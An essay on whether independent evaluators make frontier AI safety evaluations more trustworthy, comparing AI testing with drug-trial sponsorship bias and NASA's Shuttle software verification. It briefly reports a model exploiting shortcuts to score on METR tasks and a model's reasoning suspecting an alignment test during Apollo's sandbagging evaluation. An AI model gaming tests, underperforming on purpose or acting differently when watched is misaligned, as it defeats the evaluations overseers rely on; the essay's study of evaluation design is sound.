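# Does organizational independence make AI safety evaluations more trustworthy?

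## What evaluator independence means and how it could change a result

A frontier AI safety evaluation is a test or review meant to show whether one of the most capable AI models of its time has dangerous abilities, behaves dangerously or lacks adequate safeguards. The companies that build these models evaluate them, and so do outside organisations, including the nonprofit METR, the research organisation Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). How much an evaluator's independence improves the result depends on the kind of independence, because an evaluator can be independent of the company in one respect but not in another.

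In a typical test of abilities, the evaluator sets the model tasks, such as attacking a simulated computer network, and scores how many it completes. The evaluator also chooses the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and limits how much computing the model may use. These choices can change the score a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI raised the limit for its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. The playbook also gives an example from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR first estimated about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to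 about 6 after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

Other evaluations rely on expert judgement. For two releases, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then score how much it would help a novice, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Companies use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add beforehand. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies' safety frameworks typically assess first what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside findings have sometimes changed what companies release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites safety problems that UK AISI and its American counterpart found in testing and that developers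 addressed before release.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why in-house evaluation tends to fall short. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, which close-knit teams reinforce. They also have deadlines to meet and a market position to protect, which can put pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. A company lacks credibility when it vouches for its own model, even though it knows the model from the inside. An outside evaluator may have no conflict of interest but still see too little of the model to judge the risk.

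### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago and divided independence into three parts. NASA, which had contractors check the Space Shuttle's flight software independently of its developers, takes the division from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means checks on software by people other than its developers. NASA's *IV&V Overview* defines the three parts briefly, and its *IV&V Surveillance* gives fuller definitions from the agency's own standard.

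Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem it should solve. This is meant to catch subtle errors that people close to the work overlook. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* also calls for checkers to use their own tools. If they have to share the developer's, they should test those tools separately, because a flaw in a shared tool could hide a flaw in the software. AI evaluators face a similar choice. OpenAI asks outsiders who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on how to get the best performance. That help probably makes a dangerous ability easier to find, but it also makes the evaluator's results depend partly on the developer's tools.

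Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves which parts to examine, how, and when. They must also be able to report their findings without the developers' approval.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the evaluation budget. The evaluators need not control it themselves if they have enough money to finish the work and nobody uses the budget to pressure them.

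Real arrangements have these qualities to different degrees. The National Academies committee put the US Navy's Trident submarine programme at the strict end, with one naval laboratory writing the software and a separate one checking it. It put "embedded" checkers at the loose end and thought them barely independent. They work for the developer, answer to the same level of management as the developers and sit in the same reviews. In the Air Force's experience, though, the further the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them.

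AI companies now use "embedded evaluator" for something different, an outsider with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun to give a METR team such access. Such a team keeps its own employer and managers, which the committee's embedded checkers did not have, but it may still pick up the assumptions of the people it works beside.

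### Six decisions a company can keep or give up

A label such as "third-party" gives little information about where an evaluation depended on the company. Asking who made each of six decisions is more useful. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies currently largely control the process, including what evaluators assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public sees.

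1. Who picks the evaluator. Outside evaluations typically happen because the company agreed to one or commissioned it. NASA treats a similar arrangement as a weak point. When a contractor hires its own checker, the agency can send in a second team to confirm that the checking takes place and that the findings reach the right people, since the checker's contract is with the contractor and NASA has no direct line to it.

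2. Who pays. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or subsidised use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

3. Who sets the questions and methods. An evaluator may write the test tasks and have no say in what counts as harm or how to score the answers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat these as separate powers, and an evaluator with only the first is working inside somebody else's design.

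4. Who grants access. With black-box access an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs; with white-box access it can also examine the internals. Time, computing and company documents matter as well. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the computing, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. The word "embedded" does not settle the matter either. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them while arguing that they fell short of the employee-level access the company had pledged.

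5. Who controls publication. Under contract terms that OpenAI has published, assessors must submit their work for written approval before they publish it. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical-risk assessments have appeared after such a review. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

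6. Who must act on the findings. A company may receive a damning report and release the model anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) contains the warning that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

NASA's rule against developer approval bears only partly on the fifth decision. It protects the checkers' ability to report to programme managers, who can order changes, but it does not guarantee the public access to the findings. An AI evaluator could be completely free to report to a company's board but barred from publishing. Whether that is good enough depends on who needs to rely on the result.

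### Being trusted and being trustworthy

People can trust an evaluator without knowing how reliable it is. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Fathom, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems. No US state had yet enacted a scheme to license one, so the respondents almost certainly weren't judging a track record.

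Whether a report is trustworthy depends on how the evaluator came to write it. Brundage and colleagues describe the aim of auditing as "justified confidence", and justifying the confidence is the hard part. A favourable report on a model is informative only if a dangerous model would probably not have received one. If the evaluator would have written the same thing either way, a reader learns nothing from the report, even if the evaluator owns no shares in the company and took none of its money. Conversely, a careful in-house team that publishes everything it finds may deserve more trust than it gets.

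A dangerous model gets an unfavourable report only if the evaluator finds the danger and the finding reaches the reader. Audit quality has been defined similarly in accounting. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng credit DeAngelo (1981) with defining it as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it.

Let d be the chance that the evaluator finds a real danger, and r the chance that a finding, once made, reaches the reader. A dangerous model then gets a clean report with probability 1 − d·r. Let p be the chance, before any evaluation, that the model is dangerous. If safe models always pass, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous after all:

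p(1 − d·r) / [p(1 − d·r) + (1 − p)]

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous (p = 10%). An in-house team knows its models well and finds 80 of the 100 dangers (d = 0.8), but the company softens or withholds many of its findings, so only 60% reach the reader (r = 0.6). The reader therefore learns of 48 dangerous models. The other 52 get clean reports, as do the 900 safe models, so 5.5% of the models with clean reports (52 of 952) are dangerous.

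| Evaluator | d | r | Chance that a dangerous model gets a clean report | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 0.8 | 0.6 | 52% | 5.5% |
| Outside, thin access | 0.5 | 0.95 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| Outside, full access | 0.8 | 0.95 | 24% | 2.6% |

The outside evaluator with limited access reports almost everything it finds, but it finds much less. Its clean report is no stronger evidence of safety than the company's own. Even if it reported every finding, a clean report would still leave a 5.3% chance of danger, because its access restricts what it can find. With full access and the same freedom to report, that chance falls to 2.6%.

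The example also shows how trust can differ from trustworthiness. A reader who wrongly assumes that the in-house team discloses 95% of its findings will conclude from its clean report that the remaining risk is 2.6%, when it is actually 5.5%.

### What the example leaves out

The example generously assumes that safe models always pass. If one safe model in ten got an unfavourable report by mistake, the in-house figure would rise only slightly, to about 6%, but an unfavourable report would no longer prove that a model is dangerous, and companies would have better grounds for disputing it. The example also treats danger as a single yes-or-no property and assumes that every finding is equally likely to reach the reader. A company might let minor findings through and contest the serious ones, which would make r lowest for the findings that matter most.

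It also assumes that an evaluator can gain access without losing freedom to publish, which is doubtful. OpenAI's contract terms treat an unreleased model's outputs, and the assessor's own work based on them, as confidential information. Greater access may therefore limit what an evaluator can publish. If full access reduced r from 0.95 to 0.6, the outside evaluator would have the same numbers as the in-house team.

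A biased choice of questions also lowers d, which is easy to miss because each test may be honest and competent. Suppose the outside evaluator with full access catches 80% of the dangers it looks for, but the company has set a scope that leaves out a quarter of possible dangers. Then d is 0.6, and the risk after a clean report rises from 2.6% to 4.6%. Timing can also narrow the scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and dangers in the company's own monitoring and controls.

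Some obstacles to finding danger have little to do with who employs the evaluator. For example, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, whether the evaluators are in-house or external. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. Access to that reasoning helped Apollo notice the problem.

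Finally, the example covers one evaluator at a time, but a reader often has both a company's report and an outsider's. If the in-house team and the outsider with limited access missed dangers independently of each other, two clean reports together would leave a risk of 2.9%, nearly as low as a clean report from one evaluator with full access. This calculation depends on technical independence. If both evaluators use the same tools, look for the same dangers and make the same mistakes, the second report lowers the risk by less, even if it comes from a separate organization. Kalkar and colleagues think there is a real risk of such overlap, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and many of them share social circles and views about AI risk with the companies' staff.

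Of the six decisions, those about questions and access mainly affect d, and control of publication affects r. Whoever picks and pays the evaluator can affect both, by choosing one that searches less thoroughly or reports less freely. The formula doesn't include the duty to act, because it covers only what the reader believes. Nobody can simply look up d for a frontier model, since a danger that every evaluator missed stays unknown until it does harm. Researchers can get closer to an answer when parties with and without a stake in the result have tested the same kind of product many times, as they have with drugs.

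## Drug trials paid for by the drug's maker

The pharmaceutical industry pays for most clinical trials, including many trials of its own products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an estimate of 70% and an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparator, such as a placebo or a competing drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received which treatment. Universities, governments and rival companies sometimes test the same drugs, so researchers can study the sponsorship effect, which is the difference in a drug's reported results when its maker pays for the study.

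### What the pooled studies found

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers included more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

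The main results are risk ratios, meaning the share of industry-sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the share of other studies with one. For efficacy, or how well the product worked, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), or 67 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies on the same assumption.

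Only four papers compared results on harms. Their pooled ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry-sponsored studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely as others to report reassuring results about harm. This gap matters for AI safety because testing for dangerous abilities is more like looking for a drug's side effects than measuring its benefits.

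Medical reviewers' standard checks for bias cover how a trial randomised its patients, whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, how many patients dropped out, whether the blinding was adequate and whether outcomes were reported selectively. Lundh and colleagues found that industry studies did better than other studies on blinding and no differently on most of the other checks. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) had already reported the same pattern. The odds of an outcome that favoured the sponsor were about four times as high in company-sponsored studies, yet none of the 13 studies that examined methods rated the industry's research as poorer.

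The checks probably missed the bias because they assess only whether the comparison within each trial was fair. A well-run trial can still compare a new drug with a weak competitor, or be the only one of four that the company published. Authors can also draw a more favorable conclusion than their data support. The Cochrane review found some evidence of this, since results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) includes the reviewers' list of ways a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. Standard checks mainly cover the steps between those two.

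### Reviews since 2017

However, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's estimated effect. Sponsored trials may differ from others in many ways besides funding, so the study made its comparisons within meta-analyses, which pool trials of similar treatments. It used a ratio of odds ratios, which falls below 1 if commercially funded trials report larger treatment effects. Across 2,725 trials, the ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06.

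That average combined two kinds of study. Studies that sorted trials by whether a company paid showed no exaggeration (1.06). In studies that sorted trials by the risk that the funder influenced the work, the high-risk trials exaggerated effects by 12% on average (interval 3% to 21%). The researchers had planned this split in advance, but they say the result needs confirmation. If it holds up, a sponsor's money matters less than its control over decisions such as who designs the trial, analyses the data and writes the paper.

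All four of the review's authors also helped build COMFIT, a larger database of 4,936 trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues use about a fifth of the data and give a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review's finding that payment alone makes no difference. One weakness of the database is that more than a third of its trials did not report who funded them.

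Simple counts still show large gaps. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports that 85% of industry-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 67% of the others. That gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers separated trials that used another drug as the comparison from the rest.

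### Why a favourable result need not be biased

Gaps like these could arise even if every sponsor behaved honestly. A company may pay to test the drugs it has good reason to think are better. It may also compare its drug with a weaker alternative, which makes the drug look good.

In an online appendix, Oostrom finds signs of both among psychiatric drugs. The analysis compares treatment arms, meaning groups of patients in a trial who receive the same treatment. Sponsored arms did 0.38 standard deviations better than all other arms. Comparing each drug only with itself cuts the gap to 0.18, so about half of it came from which treatments had sponsors, partly because placebos do less well and placebo arms never count as sponsored. For a given drug, the comparators in sponsored trials were also 0.13 standard deviations weaker, judging by how they performed in other trials. Yet holding the comparator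 constant as well barely reduces the gap, leaving 0.17 that needs another explanation.

### The same drugs with different funders

Oostrom told Drug Discovery News that the idea for the study came from reading papers that compared the same two antidepressants but had different funders and different results. The study makes that comparison systematically, using two large meta-analyses whose authors had tried to find every double-blind trial of certain antidepressants and antipsychotics, published or not. The main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms. An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of its authors, posted the data on its own website or appeared among an author's declared conflicts of interest.

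Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for a series of trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-seller. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight if funding made no difference.

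For each pair of treatments, Oostrom compares a drug's lead over the other treatment in trials involving the drug's maker with its lead in trials that don't. The difference is the sponsorship effect. In sponsored trials of paroxetine (Paxil) against a placebo, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. Without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect was therefore 14 points, although the 2-point lead comes from a single trial. The effect was positive in 4 of 5 comparisons with a placebo, 18 of 25 between antidepressants and 9 of 12 between antipsychotics.

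A regression then combines all the pairs:

y = α + β·Sponsor + γ·X + G + ε

Here y is how much better a drug did, in standard deviations, than the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective drug in the comparison. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 otherwise. X is the rating scale and publication period, and ε is unexplained variation. G gives each drug a separate baseline for each treatment it was compared with, so β reflects only differences between trials that compared the same drug with the same treatment.

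The estimate of β is 0.17 (standard error 0.05). The average lead was 0.35, so a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first in their trial, from a base of 39%.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate falls to about 0.15 when only trials run after the drug's approval are included, and to 0.10 when larger trials get more weight or trials from before 1991 are excluded. For antipsychotics alone, it is 0.09 and could be zero. Nobody assigned funders to the trials at random, the way researchers have assigned pollution auditors, so some unrecorded difference between the trials could explain part of the effect.

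The effect is larger between rival drug makers. It was 0.25 on a base of 0.30 for pairs of drugs that only industry had tested, and 0.16 on a base of 0.41 for pairs with at least one unsponsored trial. This is what one would expect if incentives drive the effect, since Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, has a financial reason to make Prozac look better than Effexor and a university does not.

The harm from the sponsorship effect depends on how much readers discount industry-funded trials. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors already do, and regulators may too. If neither did, and if better trial results cause approvals, removing the sponsorship effect would lower the share of the sample's drugs with US approval from 77% to 70%, or two fewer drugs.

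### Trial design and missing trials

Sponsors could get better results by running their trials differently or by publishing them selectively. To test the first explanation, Oostrom uses a statistical model to predict how well each drug should do in each trial, based on details in the trial reports such as the number of patients, the dose, the length of the trial and the patients' age, sex and initial severity. The model predicted an advantage for sponsored arms of only 0.006 standard deviations, about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

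The confidence interval around that 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design might explain nearly half of the effect or might have worked against sponsors. Trial reports also leave out details that could matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients. And the 4% excludes any advantage from choosing a weak comparison drug, because the method holds that drug constant.

Publication bias, the distortion that arises when favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones, seems to explain more. Oostrom used 77 unpublished trials found by the meta-analyses to check whether a drug's performance predicted publication. Among sponsored arms, each extra standard deviation of relative efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among other arms, the increase was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

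How much of the sponsorship effect publication bias explains depends on how many more trials are missing from the data. Oostrom adds missing trials back under three assumptions.

| Assumption about missing trials | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones | about 20% |
| Each of those 77 represents four trials that took place | about 50% |
| Every trial in the sample, published or not, represents four | about 90% |

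The factor of four comes from a public registry. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's sample. The calculation assumes that the registry lists every trial after 2005 and that the sample contains every registered trial that will ever appear in print. It also assumes that the missing trials show the same sponsorship effect as the 77 known ones, which matters most for the highest estimate because it counts each of the 77 nineteen times. If many of the missing trials failed to recruit enough patients, the true share would probably be lower. Oostrom's conclusion that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect is plausible, but it depends on accepting something close to the last row of the table.

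### What the regulator's files contained

For some drugs, researchers could find missing trials in the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants a drug approved must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, whether or not they are favorable. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical journal articles about them.

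| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published results from 51 of the 74 trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 to be positive. Nearly one in four of the favourable articles (11 of 48) described trials that the agency had judged negative or questionable. Overall, the published results made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full record did. Turner's group could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

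The chance that an unfavourable antidepressant trial's finding reached the reader (r in the earlier formula) was 3 in 36, or 8%, far below the 60% for the invented in-house team. The companies already knew the results of their trials, so more skilled testers or better access would have done little to correct what doctors read.

Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, found a milder version of the same pattern across all types of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. Of 164 trials, 78% were published. The articles left out 20 of the 43 main outcomes that did not favour the drug. Nine of 99 conclusions changed between the FDA's review and the article, all in the drug's favour.

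*Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* mentions a company that tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine worked no better than a placebo. OpenAI requires outside assessors to get written approval before publishing, which gives it a similar opportunity to block unfavorable findings, whether or not it ever does.

### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means publicly recording a study and its planned measures before it begins. A company can still shelve a disappointing result, but outsiders can see that a result is missing or that the authors have swapped one measure for another. A group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication for trials that began in July 2005 or later.

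Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations before the registration requirement and about 0.07 after it. Among registered trials the effect was close to zero. However, only 12% of the sample was registered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the 10% level. A 2007 US law also required companies to report trial results, and researchers were becoming more open in general during those years, so the fall cannot all be attributed to registration.

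Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 antidepressant paper by checking 30 trials of four newer drugs against the FDA's files. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% of the older ones by the update's count. They had exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. All five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, still remained unpublished.

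Registration also needs enforcement. Oostrom writes that only about a quarter of all registered trials report results, and cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law comply with it. As of 2020, the government had never fined anyone for breaking it.

### Choosing the opponent

The 0.17 leaves out whatever a sponsor gains by choosing a weak opponent, because Oostrom compares only trials with the same opponent. Several companies sell competing statins, which lower cholesterol, and pay for trials between them. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 published trials that compared a statin with another drug. They called one drug in each trial the test drug, usually the newer statin. Among the 95 trials with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug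 were 20 times as high if its maker was the funder, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few trials, and the first could be anywhere from 4 to 93.

Most of the researchers worked at the University of California, San Francisco, whose press release, *Drug company funding of drug trials greatly influences outcome*, exaggerates the finding by describing these odds ratios as "20 times more likely". Suppose a drug wins 20% of the trials that its competitors fund, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 5 to 1, so the drug would win 83% of the trials that its own maker funds. That is about four times as likely, which is still a very large difference.

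But when Bero and colleagues compared all industry-funded trials with the rest, they found no clear difference in results. Some of the industry funding came from the maker of one drug and some from the maker of the drug it was tested against, so the biases could cancel out. This may also have reduced the average difference in the 2023 review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, which compared commercial with non-commercial funding. Knowing which company paid for a trial is much more useful than knowing only that it had industry funding.

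One way to bias a trial that compares two drugs is to choose unequal doses. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared unequal doses. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes an older set of trials in which the drug under study usually got the higher dose when doses were unequal.

The choice of patients can matter just as much. Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. Researchers without a sponsor concluded in 1996 that it worked for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that even the herb's strongest supporters did not expect it to work for patients as ill as those in Pfizer's trial. Both findings could be correct, because they applied to patients with different severities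 of depression.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect. Careless measurement tends to blur the difference between a drug and a placebo, so a company with a good drug has reason to run a careful trial. This may be why industry trials do well on checks such as blinding. An AI company testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and a weak test makes that result more likely. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, models did better with a higher token limit, so a company that stopped at the lower limit would have made its model look safer even if it reported every result. This resembles the unequal doses in the statin trials, except that the AI company gains by limiting its own product.

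The good methods of industry drug trials therefore offer little reassurance about AI evaluations, and the case for evaluators who choose their own methods is probably stronger than the drug figures suggest. However, an AI company would suffer if it released a model that did serious damage, so it has its own reasons to look hard for dangers, at least when it keeps the findings private.

Drug trials also have standard outcome measures. About 85% of the antidepressant trials in Oostrom's sample used the same rating scale, and the standard measure counts a patient as responding if the score falls by at least half, ideally at eight weeks. Oostrom could therefore compare trials on the same measure. AI evaluators have far more freedom to choose tasks, tools and scoring methods, and a scoring decision alone halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. This gives an AI company more room to reach the result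 it wants. It also makes bias harder to prove, since a company and an outsider could get different results while both measuring honestly.

Even agreed outcomes can be poor measures of what matters. Of the 192 statin trials, 189 measured stand-ins such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks or deaths. AI safety tests have the same weakness, because completing a simulated attack is only a stand-in for causing real harm. Having a more independent evaluator run the same test would not remove this weakness.

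Oostrom could estimate a sponsorship effect because researchers had tested the same drugs hundreds of times over four decades. A frontier model may have only one in-house evaluation and one or two outside ones before its successor is released. With so few tests, nobody can tell how much of any difference in results comes from the company's interest and how much from chance or method, even if the bias is large.

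AI tests cost far less to repeat than a $35 million drug trial. Before release, a company can run a test many times and report the run it prefers, much as some companies have done with private attempts on AI leaderboards. But after release, outsiders can quickly and cheaply check at least the results that do not require special access, which is seldom possible with drug companies' claims.

The largest difference may be that the FDA had the full set of trials when it decided whether to approve a drug, even though selective publication misled doctors. No US agency receives all of a company's test results before a frontier model goes on sale. Some outside evaluators see part of the evidence, usually by agreement with the company. Selective reporting on the scale of the older antidepressant trials would therefore do more damage in AI, because it could mislead both the public and the people deciding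 whether a model is safe. It would also be harder to discover, because Turner's group needed the FDA's files to find it in the drug trials.

Pre-registration is the remedy from medicine that AI companies could most easily copy. Before testing, a company or an outside evaluator could record the model version, the planned tests, the computing limit and the score that would count as dangerous. Afterwards, it could account for every planned test. An in-house team could do this without giving up control of the evaluation. Pre-registration would suit fixed tests better than attacks that experts improvise, and someone outside the company would have to follow up on missing results.

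Drug trials offer much less evidence on whether independent evaluators find more. A university can test the same pill as the manufacturer and observe its patients just as closely, whereas an outside AI evaluator with black-box access can't examine a model as closely as the company's own staff can.

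## NASA's independent software checks on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle offers better evidence on whether outsiders find dangers that insiders miss, because NASA's outside checkers could examine the same code as the people who wrote it. The Shuttle could not fly without that code. IBM wrote the primary flight software, which ran on four computers during launch and re-entry. Rockwell wrote a smaller backup program, which ran on a fifth computer and could take over if the primary software failed. Rocketdyne wrote the software that controlled the main engines.

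### How IV&V came to the Shuttle

A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated after the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to the National Academies' *The Silent Safety Program Revisited*, the commission criticised NASA's safety offices for, among other failings, lacking independence from the organisations they checked. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, warned NASA's managers against cutting back expensive software tests, since a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

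At the commission's suggestion, the National Research Council appointed a panel to audit NASA's response. The panel reported in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) that IBM was doing the "independent" verification and validation of software it had produced itself. NASA's Johnson Space Center did some further checks. The panel wanted NASA to give the job to people outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. A House committee made a similar recommendation in March 1988. In May, NASA expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics, a separate firm, to include this work.

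NASA followed only part of the panel's advice. The checkers now worked for a different company from the developers, but they still reported to the Shuttle programme office, which also managed the developers. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended taking the checkers out of that office's control, but NASA did not do so.

### The programme office tries to end the contract

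By 1992 Intermetrics and its subcontractor had 24 people working on independent verification and validation (IV&V) of the Shuttle's software, down from 40, and they covered six areas of work instead of 15. The programme office planned to end the contract by October. Its managers believed that the software and the developers' own procedures were mature enough to do without IV&V, and that NASA could spend the money better elsewhere. But they acknowledged that IV&V had been valuable and effective, and said they would keep a strong programme if funding were not an issue.

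The contract for the outside checks cost $3.2 million a year, about 5% of the roughly $60 million NASA paid the software's developers annually. With other costs, such as the laboratory where NASA tested the software, the total was well over $100 million.

NASA asked the National Research Council to review the decision before it took effect, and the council appointed a committee of ten specialists, chaired by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson. NASA paid for the review and told the committee to assess only whether independent verification and validation (IV&V) was needed, not how well Intermetrics was performing it. The members found this difficult because the case for IV&V depended partly on what the checkers could do. They nevertheless rejected the programme office's plan, concluding in *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) that the development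 process was "not adequate without IV&V".

### What the outside checkers found

Since 1988, the outside checkers had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, NASA's formal records of software errors. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Another three concerned errors that could be fatal only in situations that NASA's procedures or the Shuttle's physical limits already ruled out. According to the National Research Council, the ordinary process had missed several of the most serious errors.

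Four of the 12 errors were in the connection between the primary and backup software. One could have shut down all of the Shuttle's main engines. The other three could have destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew if the astronauts had needed the backup software while aborting a launch. Such errors could stay hidden through many normal flights and appear only after something else had gone wrong. The developers could also easily miss them because IBM concentrated on the primary software and Rockwell on the backup. The committee later explained that the developers' testing had not removed all the errors in how each program handled the connection.

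Five other reports came from an upgrade to the Shuttle's computers. Programmers had used parts of memory addresses that the processor reserved for its own internal instructions. This could have sent the software to an unknown location in memory. NASA gave these errors its lowest severity ratings because it could fix them by changing documents and a programming tool. The committee said the consequences could have been worse if nobody had dealt with them.

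The ratings also don't measure how likely an error is to cause harm, so the 12 Severity 1 errors did not necessarily come close to causing a disaster. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes several potentially fatal errors that could cause harm only with very unlikely timing. One would have mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of the booster rockets igniting.

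Orr tested the primary software before the first Shuttle flight and later compiled a history of its most dangerous errors. People discovered seven of these errors only after NASA had put the software into use on missions, all between 1981 and April 1988, the month before NASA expanded the Intermetrics contract. IBM's own staff appear to have found or first raised four of them. Two appeared in the simulator NASA used to train crews, and a NASA subcontractor found the last by reading the code.

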